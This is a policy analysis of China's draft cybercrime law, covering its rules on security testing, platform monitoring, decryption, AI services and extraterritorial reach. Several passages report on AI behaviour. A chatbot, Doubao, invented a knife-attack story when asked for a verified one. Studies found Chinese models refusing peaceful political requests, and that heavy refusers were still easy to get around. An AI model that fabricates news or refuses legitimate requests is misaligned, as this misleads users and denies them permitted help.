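The strictest part of article 25 is also the easiest to defend. A careless security test can crash a hospital's booking system or expose the records it was meant to protect. Security staff cannot tell from the first few seconds of traffic whether a stranger means well, and criminals caught inside a network can claim they were doing research. Some people who find flaws demand money to keep quiet. Police who know which addresses a testing company uses can more quickly distinguish its tests from a real attack.

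Other countries also punish people who enter computer systems without authorisation, including some who mean no harm. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge researchers who act in good faith, but this is only a policy, and the law still requires authorisation. In a well-known Chinese case, by contrast, a researcher was detained after reporting a flaw. Yuan Wei found it in the dating site Jiayuan in late 2015 and reported it through WooYun, a platform for such discoveries. The company thanked him and fixed the flaw, then went to the police, who detained him in 2016. WooYun went offline that summer.

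Human Rights Watch calls articles 24 and 25 "undue restrictions" on legitimate research without distinguishing the permission requirement from the other rules. The advance notice requirement is harder to justify than the permission requirement, because criminals will ignore it and it burdens owners who have already agreed to a test and want it done quickly. A register of testing companies, with a report shortly after each test of an important network, would give the police much of the same information without making owners such as hospitals wait for a test.

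Article 15 creates another obstacle, which Human Rights Watch does not mention. Testers rely on programs that can enter or control computers, and volunteers write many of the best ones and give them away online. Anyone who writes such a program would have to file it with the authorities and record the real identity of everyone who obtains it. A company with 50 customers could do this, but a graduate student who put a free program on a public website would have no practical way to know who had downloaded it, and might decide not to publish it.

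## What must companies monitor, block and hand to the police?

The draft law's fourth chapter would require phone companies, banks and websites to look for unlawful activity on their own services and stop it, without waiting for a complaint or a police order. Article 40 repeats this duty for ten kinds of online service, from games to blockchains, and lists the prohibited activities that each provider must detect, prevent, block and deal with (监测发现、防范、阻断、处置). "Unlawful" covers administrative offences as well as crimes, so a platform would have to look for fake reviews and false information along with scams.

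Article 35 also requires every "network operator" to put someone in charge of preventing cybercrime, train its staff and hold drills. The head of the organisation is the "first responsible person". The draft doesn't define a network operator, but the Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, includes anyone who owns or manages a network or provides network services. Under that definition, a school with its own wifi has the same basic duties as the internet company Tencent.

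### Four kinds of company

How closely a company would have to watch its customers depends on what it sells and what it can see:

| Company | What it must find and stop | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access provider (article 36) | Websites, network addresses and apps that break state rules; attacks on network facilities | Which site a customer visits, but not the contents of an encrypted page |
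| Cloud host (article 39) | Illegal information, websites and apps; malicious code; attack traffic; illegal VPNs | Files on its servers, unless the customer has encrypted them |
| Search engine (article 40) | The spread and promotion of illegal information | Users' queries and the pages in its index |
| Payment service (article 40) | Payments for illegal or abnormal transactions, for instance those with unusual amounts | Names, amounts and times |

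The access provider could meet much of its duty by blocking addresses on an official list, but must also act when regulators notify it of an offence. Because it cannot read encrypted pages, it would have to block a whole site to stop one article. Phone companies have similar duties under article 37, aimed at fake base stations, lines that customers have moved without permission, and equipment that relays criminals' calls.

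Taken literally, article 39 of the draft would make a cloud host search customers' private files, such as an accountant's backups, for illegal information, because it doesn't distinguish them from public websites. Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law, by contrast, concerns information that users publish. Chinese users already worry about companies inspecting their private files. In 2022 a novelist who writes as Mitu said that the office program WPS had locked her out of an unpublished manuscript of more than a million characters. The company behind WPS replied that it had only blocked a shared link to a document that broke the rules.

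Article 40 also contains a consumer protection that Human Rights Watch doesn't mention. Search engines would have to check the credentials of paying clients, cap the share of paid results on a page and label those results clearly. In 2016 a student named Wei Zexi died of cancer after paying for an unproven treatment he found through Baidu, China's largest search engine. Regulators issued similar rules on paid results later that year.

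The payment clause covers "abnormal" transactions as well as illegal ones, so it can apply to payments that break no law. If 2,000 people each sent 50 yuan to the wife of a detained lawyer, the account would look unusual, and a cautious company might block the money before checking whether anything was wrong.

### What reaches the police

Human Rights Watch says that articles 34 to 51 would oblige providers "to constantly monitor user behavior" and to report broadly defined problems, such as AI-generated rumours, to the police and other authorities. Article 40(10), which it cites for the rumours, requires AI services to detect and stop them but not to report anyone. The rest of article 40 and articles 36 to 39 contain no duty to report anyone either.

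Under the general reporting duty in article 35(5), a network operator that finds a threat of attack, or a clue to an online offence, must deal with it, keep records, tell the police and cooperate with their investigation. Separate reporting duties apply to AI services, to security companies, and to any operator that finds an account, line or app being used for an offence. So although Human Rights Watch cites the wrong item, its description of the overall effect is mostly right. The draft doesn't use the word "constantly", but a payment service can't notice unusual amounts without checking every payment.

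The breadth of article 35(5) is a bigger problem than Human Rights Watch's short summary suggests, because it sets no minimum level of seriousness. If a moderator deleted a post that wrongly claimed bus fares would double, the moderator would apparently also have to report the user, since article 28 would make publishing false information an offence.

Existing law already requires a good deal of reporting:

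- Under article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law, operators that discover prohibited information must delete it, keep records and tell the "relevant main oversight departments", which need not be the police.
- Under the fraud law, internet companies pass clues about fraud to the police or to regulators, depending on the type and level of risk, and the authorities must tell the company what happened.
- Under the Counterterrorism Law, telecom and internet companies must delete terrorist or extremist content and report it to the police or another responsible department.

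Platforms already monitor what users post. In a commentary on the news site Huanqiu, Fang Yu describes a system under the Cybersecurity Law in which users must not publish illegal content, platforms watch in real time and regulators enforce the rules. The draft would mainly change who receives platforms' reports and how many offences they must report. A platform that now tells the internet regulator about a false post would have to tell the police, who could detain whoever wrote it.

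### Do small companies get an easier version?

Under Article 5, a provider's duties should match its type of service, size and ability. The principle is sensible, because a hobby forum with one volunteer moderator cannot screen posts the way Tencent does. But the draft sets no thresholds, so the forum's owner would have to guess how much monitoring was enough and might be fined for doing too little. The European Union's Digital Services Act, by contrast, reserves its heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor what users store or send, which is nearly the opposite of the Chinese approach.

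Some of the uncertainty might disappear later, because article 34 requires the details to be set out in laws, State Council regulations or mandatory national standards. The police ministry would write the standards with the internet regulator, the standards agency and others. China publishes its mandatory standards, so companies could read them, but it is less clear whether users could influence them.

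### The case for monitoring, and its results against fraud

Preventing fraud is the best reason to make companies monitor their users. Victims believe the scammer's story and often complain only after their money is gone. A bank may detect the fraud sooner if, for example, a dormant account receives money from 40 strangers in one morning and sends it on within minutes. The fraud law therefore already requires banks to monitor suspicious transactions and lets them delay a payment while they check it.

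Caixin reports that the authorities blocked almost ten million scam calls a day in 2025. Sixth Tone's *China’s Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law Comes Into Effect* reports that victims recovered about $1.7 billion in 2021, the year before that law took effect. Neither figure measures how many blocked calls were legitimate or how much money people would have lost without the blocking. The fall in recorded fraud cases since late 2025 is more persuasive evidence that monitoring works, though monitoring may explain only part of the fall.

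None of this evidence supports the wider duty to look for "illegal information". A bank that stops a suspicious transfer can call the customer and learn within an hour whether it was a scam. A platform that finds a post accusing officials of hiding a chemical leak has no comparable way to check whether the accusation is true, and may have to rely on what those officials say.

### Liability and the removal of lawful content

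Besides fines, companies would face two kinds of lawsuit. Article 63 would let someone who lost money to a cybercrime sue a company that had contributed to the loss by neglecting its duties, and the company would pay according to its fault. For example, a victim would have a reasonable claim if a payment service's software flagged a transfer to a known scammer and staff ignored the alert. Article 64 would let prosecutors, regulators and "relevant social organisations" bring a public-interest suit if a provider's failures harmed many people or the interests of the state or the public. The fraud law already allows similar claims over fraud, and article 75 of the Cybersecurity Law has a general clause on civil liability.

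The draft creates no matching right to sue for people whose lawful posts or shop pages are removed by mistake. They might sue for breach of contract, but most platforms' terms allow removal. A company unsure about a post therefore risks fines and lawsuits if it leaves the post up, but usually nothing worse than an angry user if it takes it down.

Nie predicts that fear of penalties will "inevitably" lead firms to censor more than the law requires. Experiments in other countries are consistent with this. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a nineteenth-century text, long out of copyright, with ten web hosts, then complained in the name of an invented copyright society. Seven hosts took it down. In India in 2011 the Centre for Internet and Society sent deliberately flawed complaints to seven internet companies, and six removed more than they had to. The tests were small and concerned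 complaints rather than monitoring, but a duty to monitor forces companies to make many more decisions about what to remove, usually without a complaint to guide them.

The evidence from China is harder to interpret. The Citizen Lab in Toronto found that WeChat blocked 516 keyword combinations about the new coronavirus in the first six weeks of 2020, including neutral references to official policy. It could not tell how many of these the government had ordered and how many WeChat had added out of caution. Leaked Weibo documents studied by the political scientist Blake Miller showed that the company had disobeyed about 16 percent of the government's censorship directives, apparently because it feared being stricter than its competitor Tencent. Over-removal is likely but not inevitable, since platforms also lose users by deleting too much.

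It's also unclear how much pressure the draft would add. Since January 2026 the Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.45 million) when a failure to remove prohibited information has exceptionally severe consequences. That is twice the draft's maximum for providers. Chinese experts quoted by CCTV News (2026) welcomed the higher fines because they would move platforms from complying passively to policing content actively. Making individual employees liable, which one of those experts, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said would make them more diligent, may also make them quicker to delete content.

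### Technical help and decryption

Article 51 is about what companies must do when the police or the state security agencies, which handle espionage and political threats, come to them for help. Its first sentence joins two duties that Chinese law has so far kept in separate statutes:

| | Cybersecurity Law, article 30 | Counterterrorism Law, article 18 | Draft law, article 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
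| Who must help | Network operators | Telecom operators and internet service providers | Network operators |
| For what purpose | Safeguarding national security and investigating crimes | Preventing and investigating terrorist activities | All of these |
| What help | "Technical support and assistance" | Technical interfaces, decryption and other technical support and assistance | The same as for terrorism, plus 保障, roughly "backing" |
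| Who sets the details | Not stated | Not stated | The police ministry, with other departments |

A technical interface is a connection through which the authorities can obtain data from a company's systems. The existing duties to provide interfaces and decryption apply only to terrorism. The draft would extend both duties to the investigation of any crime, from murder to running an illegal lottery. They would not apply to purely administrative cases, such as a fine for an inaccurate post, but the police decide when to open a criminal investigation.

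Human Rights Watch quotes the purposes of safeguarding national security and investigating terrorist activities but leaves out investigating crimes, the purpose for which article 51 would most clearly extend the decryption duty.

The change would be smaller if the general duty of assistance already included decryption. Cui, Li and Han (2016), in *The Obligation of Decryption Assistance by the Internet Service Providers*, wrote that the law then made no provision for it outside terrorism cases. The Chinese version of their paper says more cautiously that no law had clearly settled the question. The legislature passed the Cybersecurity Law a few weeks later without settling it. Police may well have asked for decryption in ordinary cases since then, but companies could argue that the law didn't require it, which they could no longer do under Article 51.

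The draft would also slightly widen the group of organisations with this duty. ChinaFile's *Will China's New Anti-Terrorism Law Mean the End of Privacy?* (2015) predicted that "internet service providers" in the Counterterrorism Law, then a draft, would cover most online services, including cloud storage, email and WeChat. The cybercrime draft's term, "network operators", also covers organisations that only run their own networks, such as a university with its own mail server.

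The second paragraph of article 51 is vaguer and could matter more. It would let the police and state security agencies require "relevant organisations" to take "management measures and other necessary measures" to find and prevent crime and threats to national security. It does not limit these measures to a particular suspect or case.

### Missing safeguards

Article 51 requires the authorities to act "in accordance with law" and orders under its second paragraph to follow state rules. It doesn't require a judge's approval, limit decryption to serious crimes, or restrict what the police may do with the data afterwards. The ministry could add such limits in the detailed requirements.

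Other laws would provide a little protection. The Criminal Procedure Law limits covert surveillance mainly to serious crimes and requires strict approval, which the police give internally. The Counterterrorism Law has a similar approval rule and allows material from such surveillance to be used only against terrorism and extremism. But the draft does not specify whether an order to decrypt files that a company already stores counts as covert surveillance, so these limits may not apply.

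In 2016, Cui and colleagues accepted that the police sometimes need decryption, but proposed limiting it to major crimes, to cases where ordinary methods had failed or would cost too much, and to specific lines or devices. Investigators would have to destroy irrelevant material and later inform the people affected, who could object and claim compensation. Companies could appeal against unlawful requests and recover their costs. Cui and colleagues also proposed adding the words "necessary" and "major crimes" to the duty of assistance. Neither appears in DigiChina's translation of the final 2016 text or in article 51.

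### What if the company has no key?

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at each end of a conversation hold the keys. The company can usually tell the police which accounts exchanged messages and when, but it cannot decrypt the messages.

Article 51 makes no exception for this. A company could point to article 5, under which duties must match a provider's ability, and argue that it must hand over only what it has. The police could reply that a company required to provide decryption must build a service that can be decrypted. They could also use the second paragraph to demand changes, such as software that checks messages on the phone before encrypting them. The draft supports either reading, and a company that guessed wrong could be fined or lose its licence. In serious terrorism cases, the police can already detain the responsible managers for up to 15 days.

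China has dropped an explicit demand of this kind before. The final Counterterrorism Law left out a proposal that companies build a "backdoor" into their products, according to The Next Web's *China’s new counter-terrorism laws force all tech companies to decrypt information* (2015), though it kept the duty to help with decryption. Australia's 2018 law on technical assistance to the police goes further and forbids orders that would make a company build a systemic weakness into its encryption. Adding a similar ban to article 51 would protect providers that hold no keys and still let the police obtain whatever a company can already read.

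Article 51 would change little for most private conversations in China. WeChat doesn't use end-to-end encryption, so its owner can already read messages on its servers, and the Great Firewall blocks WhatsApp and Signal. The article would matter more to users of Apple's iMessage and to businesses that buy encrypted storage. It would also give any Chinese developer planning an end-to-end encrypted messaging app a good reason to keep a copy of the keys.

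## What would the draft require of AI services?

Companies that run chatbots, image generators and other AI tools would share the general duty to look for offences on their services, and four of the draft's provisions specifically mention AI. Existing Chinese rules already require most of what these provisions would require of chatbots. The bigger changes are that AI companies would have to report users to the police, and that online platforms and phone makers would have to find AI-generated content themselves.

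Article 8 of the draft commits the state to supporting AI and other technology for preventing cybercrime and to managing AI security more strictly, but it creates no duties for companies. The Cybersecurity Law has contained much the same policy since January 2026. Its new article 20, in CSET's translation, supports algorithm research and building data and computing resources, calls for better ethical norms and security supervision, and encourages the use of AI in cybersecurity.

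### Existing rules on generated content

The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), its first detailed rules on generated content, cover technology that creates or alters text, images, sound or video. Companies must verify their users' identities, review what users enter and what the system produces, and report illegal information to regulators. If someone uses a service to spread false information, the company must also take steps to correct it.

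The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) treat chatbot companies as the producers of their chatbots' output and hold them responsible for it. Under article 14, a company that discovers illegal output must stop it, adjust the model and report to the "relevant departments in charge". If it discovers a user breaking the law, it must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report the violation.

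Separate rules cover labels. The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since September 2025, require AI services to put a visible label on much of what they generate and a hidden one in the metadata, the descriptive information stored inside a file. Social media platforms must check the metadata and tell readers that a post is, might be, or is suspected to be AI-generated.

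| Draft | Duty | Closest existing rule | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 40(10) | Generative services must detect and stop users making or spreading "rumours", insults and defamation | 2022 provisions and 2023 interim measures | A duty in statute, with the draft's own fines |
| Article 41 | Online information services and phone makers must detect AI-generated content, and label or remove it if it has no label | 2025 labelling measures | Compulsory detection; removal as an option; phone makers included |
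| Article 42 | AI providers must detect and stop criminal use, keep records and report it | Article 14 of the interim measures | Police named as recipients of reports; malicious code named as a target |

The interim measures list the police among the bodies that supervise generative AI, so some reports may reach them already. Article 42 would remove any doubt by requiring reports to "public security organs and other" authorities. Article 42 may also apply to more companies than the interim measures do. The interim measures exempt AI that a business or university uses without offering it to the public, but the draft refers only to "AI service providers" and doesn't define them. A firm that sells a coding assistant only to banks might therefore have to monitor what the banks' programmers ask it to write.

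Article 42 would also require every network operator to have a system for assessing the risk of crime at key stages, such as the launch of a new technology. The current interim measures require a security assessment only for generative services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The draft doesn't require operators to send their assessments to anyone.

### A complaint about school lunches

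Suppose a father hears from a school cook that the local education bureau hid test results showing mould in the lunches. He asks a chatbot to write a short post accusing the bureau of a cover-up.

Under article 40(10), the company behind the chatbot must decide whether this is a rumour. The draft doesn't define the word, and the company is no better placed than a social media platform to check an accusation against officials. It must also decide before the father has published anything, because the duty covers making rumours as well as spreading them, whereas article 28 forbids only publishing false information. The company could face a fine for failing to stop a text that the father could lawfully write himself, as long as he didn't publish it.

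A national standard for generative AI would favour answering him. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), companies should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry both helped to draft it. The standard also allows some mistakes, since it requires at least 90 percent of sampled output to be free of 31 listed risks. But it is only recommended, whereas article 40(10) would be law. A nervous company would refuse to discuss the subject, although it could sensibly offer to write a letter asking the bureau to publish its tests.

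Article 40(10) doesn't require the company to record or report the request. Article 42 would, if the company concluded that the father was using its service to break the law. It covers "abnormal behaviour" such as carrying out offences or mass-producing malicious code, and one request for help with a complaint hardly fits that description. But if the father added that he would post the text that evening, the company might decide that he was about to publish false information. Even if article 42 did not apply, the general duty to report clues to an offence might still apply.

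The draft is silent on nearly everything that would matter to him at this point:

- whether a request that the chatbot refused still counts
- how sure the company must be before it reports him
- whether the report includes the whole conversation, and how long the company keeps its records
- whether anyone tells him about the report

The company has already verified his identity, so its report could include his name. The interim measures forbid companies from illegally sharing users' input, but a report required by statute would be legal.

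If the chatbot does write the post and he puts it on Weibo without declaring that he used AI, article 41 requires Weibo to detect that the text is AI-generated, then label or remove it. The article doesn't require a report, and it sets no threshold for text that a person has partly rewritten, such as a post that keeps only the chatbot's opening sentence.

Existing rules could already lead to most of these results, including the refusal and a report to regulators. For the father, the draft would mainly make the police more likely to hear about him.

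### The objection to policing rumours

Human Rights Watch mentions AI-generated "rumors" only in passing, but the objection is stronger than that suggests, because a chatbot company intervenes earlier than a social media platform. A platform judges a post after someone has written it, while a chatbot company judges a request for help with writing, translating or organising something. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* that outsiders can find and count deleted posts, but only the user sees a refusal.

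Chatbots can also invent stories when no one asks for lies, as a recent case shows. A woman surnamed Dong, from Shehong in Sichuan province, asked ByteDance's chatbot Doubao for a recent news story about an act of bravery that was "true and based on verifiable evidence", with an extremely sensational headline. Doubao made up a knife attack by a drunk man and a supermarket worker who disarmed him, and Dong posted the story on Toutiao, a news platform that ByteDance also owns. Jiang (2026) reports in *Police warn of criminal punishment for spreading fake AI-generated content* that the police punished her for fabricating and spreading false information. They said she had believed AI-generated content was truthful. Her posts had earned her 15 yuan (about $2.20) in nearly a year.

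Jiang mentions no penalty for ByteDance, whose chatbot wrote the story and whose platform carried it. Article 40(10) would make it easier to hold the company responsible, which seems fairer than punishing only the user. But ByteDance could have prevented this rumour by making Doubao reply that it had no such story, without judging whether Dong was a rumour-monger. The interim measures already require companies to improve the accuracy of their models' output.

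The police published a screenshot of Dong's prompts. It isn't clear whether they got it from her phone or from ByteDance, but the case shows they already use chatbot conversations as evidence. Under article 42, they might receive such conversations before beginning an investigation.

The ban on insults and defamation is easier to defend. A company can recognise that a user is trying to make a fake nude picture of a classmate without knowing any disputed facts. The internet regulator's July 2026 draft on cyberbullying would also require safeguards against AI-generated abuse, as Conventus Law notes.

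### What Chinese models refuse now

Researchers have already measured how Chinese models behave under the existing rules. Liu and colleagues tested ten models from American developers, Chinese developers and the open-weight community, which publishes models for anyone to download. In one experiment, they set the same political request in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China, a difference that general caution about politics is unlikely to explain.

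In another experiment, they varied whether the request would help people act together and whether it supported the government. The Chinese models refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the planned activity was peaceful and pro-government. They also refused some criticism that involved no organising. So the father would probably have more luck asking for a complaint than for an invitation to other parents to gather outside the education bureau, though the models might refuse both.

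Overall refusal rates can hide this pattern. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) followed several models from July to September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5 percent of the time in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, between two American models, GPT-5 at 1.2 percent and GPT-4.1 at 3.9 percent. But DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on Chinese political subjects, such as freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals, while GPT-5's were more often about political discourse and animosity in general.

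Models can refuse questions on Chinese subjects for reasons other than political censorship. In the same study, a simulated version of ChatGPT also refused most often on sensitive Chinese topics, including the one-child policy, perhaps because descriptions of suffering triggered its violence filters. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures in several languages. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often in Arabic, while the American models Claude and GPT refused more in Chinese. Some of the apparent refusals in that study occurred because the model failed to identify the person.

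The within-model experiments are the best evidence because they compare each model with itself. They can't show how much of the difference comes from regulation, since Chinese developers also use different training data and methods, and they can't predict how many more requests companies would refuse under article 40(10). Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most were not the hardest to get around. This works against the ministry's purpose, because someone who makes a living from invented disasters will keep rephrasing the request, while the father may give up after the first refusal.

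### Finding content without a label

The police ministry's draft would require platforms to detect AI-generated content, a duty absent from the labelling rules that the ministry had jointly issued ten months earlier, in March 2025. Two days after the ministry published the draft, Yu Yonghe, who heads the network management technology bureau at the Cyberspace Administration of China, explained that the labelling rules took account of what platforms could recognise, and of their costs. The rules rely instead on users' declarations and on the traces that platforms do find, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*.

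Yu reported that in four months the main AI services had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content, while the main social media platforms had added prominent notices to more than 220 million. That is about one notice for every 700 labelled items, but the ratio is a poor measure of how much the platforms miss, because most chatbot answers never leave the chat. In a survey by the secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee, 60 percent of internet users said the labels helped them identify AI-generated content.

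Hidden labels work only while they stay attached to the content. A screenshot of a picture usually loses the original metadata, and text copied from a chatbot has none. A platform then has to judge from the content itself, and the evidence on how well software does this is mixed:

- In 2023 OpenAI's own detector recognised only 26 percent of AI-written English texts in a test and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human ones. The company withdrew it within six months.
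- Commercial tools have since become much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago found in 2025 that the best one they tested made almost no mistakes on passages of medium length or longer.
- Images from real social media are harder than laboratory examples. When Chandra and colleagues tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024, a standard measure of their performance fell by 45 percent for images and 50 percent for video, compared with earlier tests.

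Even a very good detector would make many mistakes on a large platform. If people wrote nine million posts a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 200, it would mislabel 45,000. A mistaken "AI-generated" label does little harm on a holiday photograph, but it would discredit a genuine video of police beating a protester. The labelling measures let a platform describe doubtful content as "suspected" AI. Article 41 doesn't mention this category, allows removal instead, and gives the person who posted the content no way to appeal.

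The duty on phone makers is new, and its meaning is uncertain. The labelling measures cover AI services, social media platforms, app stores and users, but not manufacturers. The law firm CMS lists the duty among the points foreign companies should note. Read narrowly, it would require a company such as Xiaomi to check only what its phones' own AI features produce, such as a portrait with a new background. But article 41 refers to AI-generated information in general, which could include pictures received in private messages. To find those, a phone maker would have to make the phone examine its owner's files. Encryption would not prevent this, because the phone has to decrypt a picture to display it.

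The draft also leaves unclear how officials would punish a manufacturer. Article 60 sets the fines for breaches of article 41, but it applies to telecom, financial, internet and other "service providers". Most large phone makers run app stores or cloud storage, so they provide services too, but a company that only made phones could argue that the fines did not apply to it.

### The criminal uses of AI

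The case for these duties begins with frauds that victims had little chance of noticing. In April 2023 a fraudster video-called the owner of a technology company in Fuzhou, using AI to imitate a friend's face and voice. The owner transferred 4.3 million yuan (about $620,000) within ten minutes. A phone that could recognise a synthetic face during a call might have prevented this, which is probably the best argument for including manufacturers in article 41.

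Invented news is more common and usually less harmful. In June 2026, according to Jiang, the authorities in Shanxi province publicised five cases of AI-made rumours. They included a fictitious fire at a concert venue and a fictitious road accident with three deaths. An employee in Datong used AI to invent a workshop explosion that burned a worker's whole face. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China had helped to publish a similar list of widely shared stories, according to Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* (2025). Stories like these can cause panic, and a model that will write 100 of them in an hour makes them much easier to produce.

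The best justification for Article 42 is that an AI company can sometimes see a crime that nobody else can. In August 2025 the American company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. Each victim knew only about its own break-in, but Anthropic could connect them through one user's activity. A duty to keep records and tell the police is reasonable in a case like that. An exception for security companies would help, since they may also generate malicious code in bulk to test their clients' defences.

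Such a duty would miss many offenders. In late 2023 Chinese police arrested four people over a ransomware attack on a company in Hangzhou. The suspects said they had improved their program with ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in China. Criminals can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where no company sees what they ask. The people most exposed to article 42 would be those who use an ordinary Chinese chatbot under their verified names, which skilled criminals have good reason to avoid.

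## How far would the law reach beyond China?

Article 2 and the fifth chapter (articles 52 to 56) of the draft would let the Chinese authorities act against scam gangs, VPN makers and government critics who reach Chinese internet users from other countries. Human Rights Watch calls the draft's reach abroad "problematic" but says little about how the articles differ. They apply to different people under different conditions, and only one sanction, the confiscation of criminal proceeds, would need a court's approval.

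| Article | Who | What they must have done | Sanction | Role of a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Chinese citizens abroad; foreign people and companies serving users in China | Broken any rule in the draft and harmed national security, the public interest or someone's lawful rights | "Legal liability", mainly the draft's fines and detention | None for fines and detention, except on appeal |
| 53 | Foreign providers serving users in China | Supported or helped cybercrime | Technical blocking by the Cyberspace Administration of China | None |
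| 54 | Foreigners | Committed fraud, gambling, obscenity or similar crimes aimed at China | Freezing of the proceeds and anything bought with them; limits on investment; confiscation | A court must hear the case before confiscation |
| 55 | Foreigners | Made or spread false information online that harms China's sovereignty, security, development interests or public interest | Freezing of property; limits on entry and investment | None |
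| 56 | Chinese citizens | Received a criminal punishment for breaking chapter 3 online across the border | Exit ban of six months to three years | A court convicts, but the police decide on the ban |
| 56 | Foreigners | Broken chapter 3 online | Entry ban of no stated length | None |

### Citizens and companies abroad

Article 2 says only that the authorities will pursue offenders' legal liability "in accordance with law". A law on ethnic unity, in force since July 2026, uses nearly the same words. The American legal scholar Donald Clarke, in *Extraterritorial criminal liability*, gives two readings of that clause. It may merely refer to liability under other laws, or it may override the Criminal Law's limits on prosecuting foreigners. Under those limits, China can prosecute a foreigner for a crime committed abroad only if the minimum sentence is at least three years and the act is also punishable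 where it took place. Jeremy Daum replied that the limits are weak because the Criminal Law treats a crime as committed in China if its effects occur there.

Most of the draft's own offences are administrative, so article 2 would more likely lead to a police fine or a short detention. Suppose a Chinese engineer in Toronto maintains a free VPN that her old classmates in China use to read foreign news, which is legal in Canada but which article 44 would forbid. If the police decided that she had harmed the public interest, they could fine her up to 500,000 yuan when she next visited China, and in a serious case detain her for up to 15 days. If she became a Canadian citizen, she would automatically lose her Chinese nationality, as Song and Guan (2026) explain in a commentary on China's border rules, but article 2 would still cover her as a foreigner serving users in China.

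Chinese citizens already risk punishment at home for what they post abroad. In 2018, Luo Daiqing, a student at the University of Minnesota, posted mocking images on Twitter that a Chinese court said denigrated a national leader. The police detained him when he went home to Wuhan the next summer, and the court sentenced him to six months in prison. The draft would let the police punish some posts written abroad without going to court.

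The fraud law of 2022 already covers Chinese citizens who commit telecom and online fraud abroad, as well as foreigners who defraud people in China or help others to do so. Article 2 would extend that reach from fraud to every rule in the draft. It requires harm, which limits it somewhat, but officials can easily claim harm to the "public interest". Other Chinese laws and drafts have a similar reach. Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments* points to the laws on data security and personal information, and CMS's *China releases draft law on anti-cyberviolence for public comment* points to the internet regulator's draft on online abuse.

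The law's reach over foreign companies depends largely on what it means to serve "users in China". The draft doesn't say that a service must aim at the Chinese market. X and Telegram are blocked there, but people reach both through VPNs, so the police could argue that both companies serve users in China. A company with no staff or money in the country could ignore a fine, but Apple couldn't because it has both there.

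Human Rights Watch cites article 53 to show that the law would apply to foreign internet services in general, but its quotation stops before the condition that the provider has supported cybercrime. Article 2 would have been better evidence because it has no such condition. The sanction in article 53, blocking, is mild compared with the other sanctions. It would hurt a foreign cloud company with thousands of Chinese customers, but would not affect a service that the Great Firewall already blocks.

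### False information from abroad

Human Rights Watch says article 55 would let the authorities punish "these foreign entities", meaning service providers, for information that "harms the interests" of the Chinese government. This summary leaves out the draft's requirement that the information be false as well as harmful. It also understates who could be punished, because article 55 covers any foreign person or organisation, including a professor who has never offered a service to anyone in China.

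The word "false" would protect that professor only if someone other than the offended government decided what was false, but Article 55 leaves that decision to the "relevant authorities". It doesn't require them to publish evidence or hear the professor's side, and it makes no exception for honest mistakes.

Chinese officials have often called foreign reporting and research false, but in one important case the government later confirmed part of it. In August 2018 a Chinese official told a UN committee in Geneva that Xinjiang had no re-education centres, although journalists and researchers had been describing mass detention there for months. That October the regional government changed its rules to provide a legal basis for "vocational" centres for people influenced by extremism, and officials began to defend the centres in public. If article 55 had been in force that summer, the authorities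 could have frozen a researcher's assets for writing that the centres existed.

In February 2021 China's broadcasting regulator banned BBC World News, saying that its reports on China had broken a rule that news must be truthful and fair. Britain had withdrawn the licence of the Chinese state channel CGTN a week earlier, so the ban may have been retaliation as much as a judgement about accuracy. Beijing also rejected a 2022 report by the UN human rights office, saying that it was based on lies fabricated by anti-China forces. The office had reported that the detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity.

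Chinese officials may call even a description of a Chinese law a smear. Clarke reports that in June 2026 Hu Weilie, a deputy justice minister, confirmed that the ethnic unity law applies to foreigners abroad and, at the same press conference, called Western reports of the law's "long-arm jurisdiction" distortions and smears.

Some foreign claims about China are false, such as the rumour that spread on Twitter in September 2022 that the army had overthrown Xi Jinping. Democracies also act against foreign disinformation. The European Union banned the Russian channel RT in March 2022, but RT's French branch was able to challenge the ban before an EU court, which heard the case and upheld the ban. A foreigner sanctioned under article 55 would have no comparable hearing, so although Human Rights Watch should have included the word "false", the omission makes little practical difference to the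 foreign critics most likely to be affected.

### The sanctions China already has

Nie says article 55 would subject ordinary people to sanctions that China has used against Marco Rubio, now the US secretary of state. In August 2020 China sanctioned both Rubio, then a senator, and Kenneth Roth, who then led Human Rights Watch. But academics have faced these measures for years. In March 2021 the foreign ministry sanctioned several people and organizations, including the German Xinjiang researcher Adrian Zenz, Joanne Smith Finley of Newcastle University and the Berlin research institute MERICS. It accused them of spreading lies and disinformation, barred the sanctioned individuals and their families from China, and froze any Chinese property belonging to the British targets.

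China had no general sanctions statute at that time, but it passed the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law three months later. According to a translated excerpt in the National Law Review, the authorities may deny entry to people on a countermeasures list, freeze their property in China, and forbid people and organisations in China to deal with them. The Chinese law firm Fangda Partners says enforcement has concentrated on foreign interference over Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tibet. Rules issued in March 2025 extended the list to people involved in foreign lawsuits that threaten China's interests, according to WilmerHale's *China Further Formalizes Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Legal Arsenal* (2025).

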